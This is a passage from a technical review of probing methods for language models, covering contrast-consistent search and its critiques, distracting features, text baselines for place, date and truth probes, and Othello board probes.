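| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS clearly finds something related to the right answers, but its advantage over asking the model directly comes mostly from T5 and would be less than 2 points without it. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for asking directly.

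Burns and colleagues wanted to find information that the models' answers don't contain, more than they wanted to beat those answers. In one test, they used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and they put the label in the middle of the prompt so that the output at the last token should contain little about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the output. CCS probes fitted on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, about as accurate as probes fitted on each dataset separately, so they can't have learned only some quirk of the reviews.

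They then tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, such as that Americans live for 10 years or that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would continue giving wrong answers while still representing the right ones. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

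This is weaker evidence than it seems. The list had little effect on most of the other models, and a list with correct answers affected the outputs in much the same way, so the strange prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA. Many of its most probable outputs became irrelevant tokens, such as numbers. UnifiedQA also has two parts, an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, and CCS stayed accurate only on activations from the encoder. On those from the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CCS on a model that actively lies. Other researchers have since trained models to answer wrongly so that they could run such tests.

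### Contrast pairs or consistency

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that use contrast pairs but not the CCS loss. Both subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each pair. One then takes the first principal component of these differences, and the other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. Their accuracies were 70.1% and 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely agree. In their experiments, CCS and the principal component method gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

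The similarity has a simple mathematical explanation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out. Let a be the score of the "Yes" version along some direction and b the score of the "No" version. The first principal component is the direction that maximises the average of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is positive when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So the simpler method rewards confidence and consistency, even though nobody designed it around logic.

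Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. The consistency loss contains the logical idea behind the method, but a meaningless direction can satisfy it. If activations hardly vary along a direction, every text gets a probability near 0.5, and any two of these add up to about 1. The confidence loss steers CCS away from such directions and towards ones along which activations vary a lot.

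Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should count only relative to how much the activations vary. In one version of their method, they look for the direction that makes the sum of the products ab as negative as possible. Scores of 1 and −1 contribute −1, but scores of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute almost nothing. The product also distinguishes pairs that the principal component treats alike. Scores of 5 and 3 differ by as much as scores of 1 and −1, but their product is 15 rather than −1.

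When Schouten and Bloem used activations for the full stop after the answer, their method was 93% to 99% accurate on three datasets, while the principal component was only 51% to 56% accurate. So the contrast pairs aren't always enough, although Emmons seems to be right about the setting that Burns and colleagues studied. Schouten and Bloem's method also has an exact solution, whereas CCS starts from random weights, and on one dataset its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 starts.

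### Why consistency can't single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that supervised truth probes often fail on negated statements. They also tested CCS and found that it sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. They argue that consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a probe has found truth. For example, the answers of someone who was certain, consistent and wrong about every question would have a CCS loss of zero.

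Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general version of this, which applies to any yes-no property of a question, such as having more than six words. If h is 1 when a question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and its confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. So a probe that answers "yes" to exactly the questions with more than six words has the lowest possible loss.

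Their second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for a pair. Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" (0.85) to "no" (0.15). Under the original loss, this lowers the total from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence loss is low when a probability is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the confidence loss, which makes the total 0.02 both before and after. Reversing the answers to any chosen questions therefore leaves the corrected loss unchanged, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any set of answers.

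The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't represent most of them, and even if it could, training might not find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. But the theorems do rule out the original argument that a low loss is a sign of truth because few other features could achieve it. Whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on which features a linear probe can read from the network and how prominent those features are.

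### Random words and Alice's opinion

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They mostly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and a dataset of film reviews in which the two versions of each prompt call the review "positive" and "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. The principal component and another clustering method then separated "Banana" from "Shed" and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. CCS was less predictable, but from many random starts it identified the added word 100% of the time.

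This is puzzling at first, because both versions of a prompt end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability, which would make its consistency loss high. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the network also encodes combinations of features, such as the exclusive-or of the label and the added word. This feature could be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Each pair would then have one high and one low version, which keeps the consistency loss low. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove the feature, because "Banana" and "Shed" are equally common among the "positive" versions and among the "negative" ones. Truth has the same form in this dataset, because the label "positive" is true for positive reviews and "negative" is true for negative ones. CCS could therefore find either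 feature, and it tends to find the more prominent one.

A more realistic test used a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated herself several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the label, so the result doesn't establish that CCS had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

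In a third test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It then presented a new text without her opinion of it. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the other methods mostly gave the right one. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS remained accurate, so it is less certain than the first two.

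Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. CCS often found a different direction.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that, with Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did better on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt instructed the model to interpret each question literally. They argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects a model's knowledge. This may not be a fair test, because CCS depends on the model evaluating whether the text is true, and the instruction may have made it do so.

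A distracting feature can also be present without anyone adding it. In one dataset that Burns and colleagues had used, the model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction in Llama-2-7B separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as guests being gracious or going hungry after a host served dinner. This direction was 53% accurate on the task, while the second most consistent direction was 70% accurate. Their method ranks directions by consistency, so it can show that a dataset has more than one candidate but not which one represents truth.

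Burns has suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

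### Cluster-Norm and the problem of unbalanced answers

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the two activations in each pair. This average preserves the added word but largely cancels truth, because one version is true and the other false. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by their averages, ideally into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Within each group, the method subtracts the average "positive" activation from each "positive" version, does the same for the "negative" versions, and rescales the results. In the "Banana" group, the exclusive-or feature is high for every "positive" version and low for every "negative" one, so the subtraction removes it.

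In a test of Mistral-7B with added random words, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. Cluster-Norm therefore improves accuracy when the distracting feature divides the data into clear groups. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help distinguish a model's knowledge from the knowledge it represents a character as having.

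Cluster-Norm could also remove truth, the feature it is supposed to protect. Whether a review is favourable is the same in both versions of a pair, so the algorithm might group favourable reviews separately from unfavourable ones. The label "positive" would then be true for every review in the favourable group, and the subtraction would remove truth too. The results suggest that this didn't happen much with Mistral, but it would be hard to check without labels.

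The original method has the same problem if nearly all the answers are "yes". If both questions in the cat example had the answer "yes", the "Yes" versions would both be 6 and the "No" versions both −1, so the subtraction would leave only zeros. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues tested only balanced datasets, and shows that imbalance can make CCS fail. Balancing a dataset normally requires labels, so the original tests relied on labels more than they seem to.

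*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) reports a tentative gain in accuracy from a new loss function. But a better loss would not answer the main objection if it still relied on consistency under negation.

### Tests on harder data in 2026

Researchers still use CCS, but increasingly as a baseline for other methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test, compared CCS and the principal component with several alternatives on two Llama 3.1 models. One alternative was to have the model label examples, put those labels in the prompt for the next round, and repeat. Another was to train a probe with labels on an easy task (comparing numbers) and apply it to a harder one.

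For school maths problems, Farquhar and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results support their claim that prominence is what matters, although they inferred prominence from the results and did not measure it separately.

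Canavan and colleagues also used political statements with two independent labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components. This failure is more worrying than the one with random words, because political leaning is a natural feature of the data and a user may not think to look for it.

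The results on imbalance were mixed. When the training set contained only correct maths solutions, CCS and the principal component did much worse than with a balanced set. When it contained only incorrect ones, they did about as well or better, which surprised the researchers because the subtraction should remove truth in both cases. When the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, most methods did poorly if at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The exception was the probe trained on number comparisons, which had an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

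In a third kind of test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give confident answers about the maths and uncertain ones about the politics, but every method's answers were about equally confident on both. Combining CCS with labelled easy examples helped only in some cases.

Some newer methods look for consistency in a model's predictions instead of its activations. Internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on correct ones when the training sets were small. They didn't test this method directly, but they did test the repeated labelling described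 above, which produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. Those labels also followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

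## How much the text alone already predicts

A probe for truth may detect an added word or a political leaning instead, because both are in the prompt. The inputs in the other studies also contain clues, since many place names are recognisably Welsh or Japanese and a list of Othello moves shows which squares have discs. Text baselines measure how much of a probe's score such clues can explain.

### Maps from newspapers

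Researchers recovered maps from text long before they probed language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied 50 large US cities using between 3 and 5 million words from each of three newspapers. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph, then used latent semantic analysis to compress the counts into a list of 300 numbers per word. Words that appeared in similar paragraphs got similar lists. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that those with similar lists were close together.

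The correlation between this layout and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Even the highest correlation accounts for only 28% of the variation. The method also gives only relative positions, so it doesn't show which direction is north or east. But Louwerse and Zwaan used the true coordinates only to check the result, so a probe can't have learned the map from labels.

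The method's success is surprising because it treats "New York" as similar to anything else that is new, including a new car. Newspaper articles also tend to open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word corpus. The counts had a correlation of 0.32 with the real map. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that even the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth.

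In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard were the first of these researchers to compare such statistics with transformers. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Word2Vec. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. They scored each probe by how much lower its average error was than that of the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates.

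Word2Vec reduced the error by 50% with a linear probe and 67% with a nonlinear one. The five transformers reduced it by 36% to 56% with the linear probe and 42% to 59% with the nonlinear one. Only the larger version of BERT did better than Word2Vec, and only with the linear probe. The probes' average errors were roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km, so they were accurate enough to get the continent right but not much more.

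Word2Vec had the advantage of more training text in this comparison, with about 100 billion words of news against BERT's 3.3 billion. According to *World Properties without World Models*, Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the study for covering only a few hundred cities and small models. They were wrong about the number of cities but right about the models, so the study doesn't show how Word2Vec would compare with Llama-2.

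### Fixed vectors on the Llama-2 data

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz compared fixed word vectors with Llama-2 on the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of the vectors for its words, ignoring word order, and then fitted the same kind of linear probe on the same training names. GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published Llama-2 scores were 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

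Some clues are easy to recognise. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words specifies a location, but a probe can combine many such weak hints.

Llama-2 does much better than this, and the improvement comes from its layers. When Barenholtz averaged the entries for a name's tokens in Llama-2-7B's input table, before any layer had processed them, the probe scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. At the best layer it scored 0.88 for both. Llama's activations have more components than the word vectors, but that explains little of the gap, because reducing them to the same 300 components lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02.

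### The right country, or the right place within it

Most of the variation in the world data is between countries. Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about a predictor that used only each place's country. If it guessed the country's average position, it would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes.

To measure how well the predictions ordered places within each country, Barenholtz subtracted the country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what was left. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage over word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country, and that richer word associations could also achieve this.

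This describes the world probe fairly but understates what Llama's activations contain. Telling countries apart reduces a world probe's error far more than ordering places within them, so the fitted weights mostly reflect differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a country label could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Removing what GloVe could predict beyond the country lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer ordering is not in the word vectors. Llama-2-7B also scored 0.80 on the US dataset, which tests the probe within a single country.

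Averaged word vectors also don't show which Springfield or which Henry a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec as well, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of historical figures that have such a vector.

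| Source of the vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
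| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. But Pythia's median error on places is about half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent lowers it a lot. Pythia evidently puts most places closer to their true position but gets some badly wrong. The match on year of death is more convincing, though Llama's median error is still smaller.

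The article vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already tied to a specific place or person, which a language model has to identify from the name, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and concludes only that fixed associations can support most of a probe's performance.

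### Whole continents held out

When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a country, their probes placed it only roughly. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and probes on every set of vectors did worse than always guessing the average, giving a negative R². For latitude and longitude, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. With the Americas held out, the Llama probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

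If Llama stored longitude along a single direction, a probe that found this direction in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania should also work in the Americas, because a straight line fitted to part of a scale also fits the rest. The probe's failure there is evidence against a single direction, although the probe may have relied on country features and missed the direction. The probe would probably also fail if the network arranged longitude in a circle, or if it placed each town by its nearest reference points, since the probe would not have learned where the American reference points are.

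The results for dates are slightly better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each period in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, and below zero for GloVe, Word2Vec and the article vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark found that holding out a century hardly matters, but their probe still trained on people who died just before and just after the missing century. Barenholtz's periods are at least 200 years long, and the earliest covers about 2,000 years.

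### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A raw comparison between a probe and a baseline doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. Garg, in a preprint from October 2026, proposes a scale for this. The floor is the best score that a set of standard methods can reach from a simple description of the input. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the headroom is the difference between the two. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

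U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg described each place name only by its spelling, counting every run of two to four characters, such as "ly", "yo", "on" and "lyo" in "Lyon". A predictor trained on these counts, using the same names as the original probes, gave a floor of 0.61 for places around the world. With this floor and a ceiling of 1, Llama-2-70B's score of 0.911 becomes (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

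| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Headroom recovered, Llama-2-7B | Headroom recovered, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Artworks | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The probes clearly predict better than spelling alone on every dataset except New York. Names in the New York data often include a borough or a street number, and for the 7B model the spelling of a name predicted its location better than the activations did. Spelling alone predicts the dates of artworks poorly, possibly because Gurnee and Tegmark put all works by the same creator on the same side of the train-test split, so a classifier can't use the dates of some Stephen King novels to predict the dates of others.

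Predictions from spelling are also slightly more accurate than those from fixed word vectors, which reached at most 0.59 for the world and 0.57 for historical figures. Part of the reason may be that Garg tried nonlinear methods as well as linear ones, and that every name has a spelling but up to 15% of the places had no word with a vector. Still, a good part of what word vectors reveal about these names may be what a reader could guess from their spelling.

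These figures are approximate. Nobody can measure the ceiling for geography, because a classifier can't learn where an unfamiliar town is, however many place names it trains on. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive U. But U could also be too high, because a better method of predicting location from spelling would raise the floor and lower U.

The choice of floor matters more than either of these. If the article vectors served as the floor, Llama-2-7B would close about half of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for places, (0.895 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), but a tenth or less for year of death. So the evidence that Llama-2-7B has more than fixed associations is fairly good for places and very weak for the dates of historical figures.

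### An Othello board without flips

Othello is the easiest case for this method because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%. Garg built three floors. The first used only the move number and the square's position, and was right 62% of the time. The second added whether either player had moved there in the last four turns, which raised accuracy to 66%. The third also used which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. It was right about 80% of the time overall and about 65% of the time on occupied squares.

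Any accuracy above the third baseline must come from working out which discs have been flipped. Garg used 1,000 random games to train new probes on the Othello-GPT network that Li and colleagues had released.

| Labels | Probe | Floor without flips | Probe accuracy | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 80% | 74% | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 0.45 |
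| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 81% | 99% | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colours was less accurate than simply assuming that no disc was ever flipped. Adding the network's activations to a record of who placed each disc made no difference to a linear probe for colours, but it raised the accuracy of a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" by 18 percentage points. A linear probe can therefore read nearly everything that the flips change if it uses "mine" and "yours", the labels Nanda and colleagues introduced.

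The 0.45 for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used in the original study, where the nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time. With the same floor, that accuracy would recover about 91% of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy.

The floor also helps to interpret a result from Hazineh and colleagues, whose probes could read about nine squares in ten after a single layer. Always answering "empty" is right only 46% of the time, so 90% sounds like most of the board. But since 81% requires no flips at all, the first layer had made only about half of the effect of the flips readable. (This is a rough estimate, because the networks and test games were different.)

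### Truth from wording alone

As a baseline, Garg predicted whether Marks and Tegmark's statements were true or false using only counts of words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of characters. Accuracy was close to 50% on most of the datasets, including 46% for cities and 45% for negated cities. The main exceptions were the two sets of number comparisons, where accuracy was 99% and 97%.

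A linear classifier on word counts gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" together contain the same words as "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France", so the two true statements have the same total as the two false ones, and no choice of scores can put both true statements above both false ones. A sum is enough for comparing numbers, because whether one number is larger depends on the difference between them. Word pairs such as "than ninety" show which number comes second, and a statement that ends in "than ninety-four" is usually false.

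A high score for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of number comparison is therefore weak evidence about the network, and a better test is whether the probe also works on another topic.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
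| Larger | Smaller | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |

In the first row, the probes close (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect score. The probes in the second row do just as well. Wording patterns learned from statements about numbers don't help with statements about Spanish, so the probes must use something that the network has added.

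In the last two rows the floor is below chance, because cues that predict one label in the training statements predict the opposite label in the test statements. A classifier that has learned to answer "false" when a sentence ends in "than ninety-four" will be wrong about "smaller than" statements every time. The 13B model's probe was right only 7% of the time, which is close to what wording alone would produce. U is not meaningful when the floor is below chance, so Garg compares the accuracies directly. The 35% for cities has a different cause. The negated statements repeat every city-country pair with "not" added and the label reversed, so a classifier that memorised the pairs gets them wrong.

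This baseline only counts letters and words, so it has no information about which words belong together. It can't rule out that a network could get 97% on Spanish translations just by registering that "silla" and "chair" often occur in the same texts. The transfer to negated translations is better evidence that the network does more than this, because there the statements with the more familiar pairing are the false ones. Neither Garg nor Barenholtz tried a baseline that measures how similar the fixed vectors for "Paris" and "France" are. It would probably do well on the affirmative statements about cities and badly on the negated ones.

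### Random labels as a control

Control tasks, the older and better-known safeguard, measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each English word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. The table gives results for probes on ELMo, an older language model. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

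| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe can learn almost any arbitrary labelling, but reducing it to 10 hidden units makes it considerably more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

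Control tasks are less useful for place names. A probe can give the right random label only for words it saw in training, and every test name in Gurnee and Tegmark's data is new. Any probe would therefore score about zero on random coordinates, and its selectivity would be about the same as its original score.

High selectivity also doesn't show that a network does more than word vectors do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But when Liétard and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two countries share a border, selectivity was 0.36 for Word2Vec and between 0.30 and 0.37 for the transformers. In both cases the vectors contain the information, but the control can't show whether any processing beyond looking up fixed vectors was needed.

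Low selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method was 74.48% accurate on random part-of-speech tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the activations, since activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label.

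### Whether word vectors count as a map

One reply to the results with fixed vectors is that word vectors are not raw text, because an algorithm has compressed billions of words into a few hundred numbers per word. If a weighted sum of those numbers gives a rough latitude, then the vectors themselves contain information about the Earth. On this view, Barenholtz has found a second system that represents geography, which doesn't weaken the evidence that the first one does.

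The reply is right that text contains geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan concluded from their newspaper maps that language encodes geography, and a system that learns from enough language will pick some of it up. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) goes further and argues that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation. Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a world model from associations between words, not that language models lack world models.

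But the reply weakens the original claim. Gurnee and Tegmark had asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a more coherent model of the world, and they took their probes as evidence for the second. If a table of word associations also counts as a model of the world, the two options no longer exclude each other, and a successful probe isn't evidence for one over the other. Anyone who makes this reply has to either accept that Word2Vec had a world model in 2013 or name something that Llama-2 has and Word2Vec lacks. The best candidate so far is the finer ordering of places within countries, which remains after controlling for both the country and the word vectors.

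The reply doesn't work against the other baselines. Letter counts contain nothing learned from a corpus, so the baseline score from spelling for New York can't come from a second map of the city. The Othello board without flips is a fixed summary of the moves, and the network represents much more than that. Averaged word vectors can't match cities to countries, for the same reason that word counts can't, so the truth probes also need something that the network computes by combining words.

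## Why training might produce these representations

Developers train language models only to predict text, but the training also makes places, dates and truth linearly readable. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with random ones. The first stage of training, on ordinary text, seems to be enough. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes transferred with little loss of accuracy between versions of the same model from before and after developers taught it to follow instructions.

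### Maps from word counts

A writer who mentions Lyon is more likely to mention Marseille nearby than Oslo. Karkada and colleagues turn this into an assumption about place names:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is the probability that names i and j occur within a few words of each other, and P(i) and P(j) measure how common each name is. C depends only on distance, so any two towns 100 km apart have the same C. The same assumption can apply to years or months, with time in place of distance.

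Word2Vec and similar methods learn from exactly these counts. Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equal to

M(i, j) = 2 · [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Suppose four cities lie at equal intervals along a railway line, and M is 1 for a city paired with itself and halves with each step between cities.

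| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

These numbers fix the arrangement of the four vectors. Their principal components, scaled to whole numbers, are as follows.

| City | Position | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
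| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Share of variation | | 52% | 29% | 19% |

The first component rises steadily from A to D, so it alone gives the order of the cities, but it places A and D too close to their neighbours. The second component separates the ends of the line from the middle. A probe can recover the exact positions as 1.4 times the first component minus 0.2 times the third. For city D, that is 2.8 + 0.2 = 3.

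Karkada and colleagues prove that with many evenly spaced words, the components are waves. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes if C falls off exponentially, as it roughly does for months and years in Wikipedia. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate a straight line. With r components, the squared error falls roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places, so halving it takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

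This offers another explanation for why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed many principal components to give accurate coordinates. If the theory is right, the network represents location with waves of different lengths, rather than coordinates that a probe could convert into degrees. A probe fitted to one stretch of a wavy curve also can't be expected to work on the rest, which is consistent with probes failing on continents left out of their training.

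### How well the theory matches real vectors

Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 traced the predicted curves, with kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more than other years. For geography, they used the 48 contiguous US states. The states aren't evenly spaced, so they computed the expected components numerically from an assumed C, choosing its parameters by eye. The resulting maps looked similar to those from Wikipedia vectors, a text embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers left out Gemma's largest component because it mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

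The comparison for states is visual and covers only 48 names. The assumption that how often two places appear together depends only on the distance between them is also doubtful for the whole world, because it ignores borders. Two French towns probably appear together more often than a French town and a German town the same distance apart. Since most of the variation in Gurnee and Tegmark's world data is between countries, borders may matter as much as distance.

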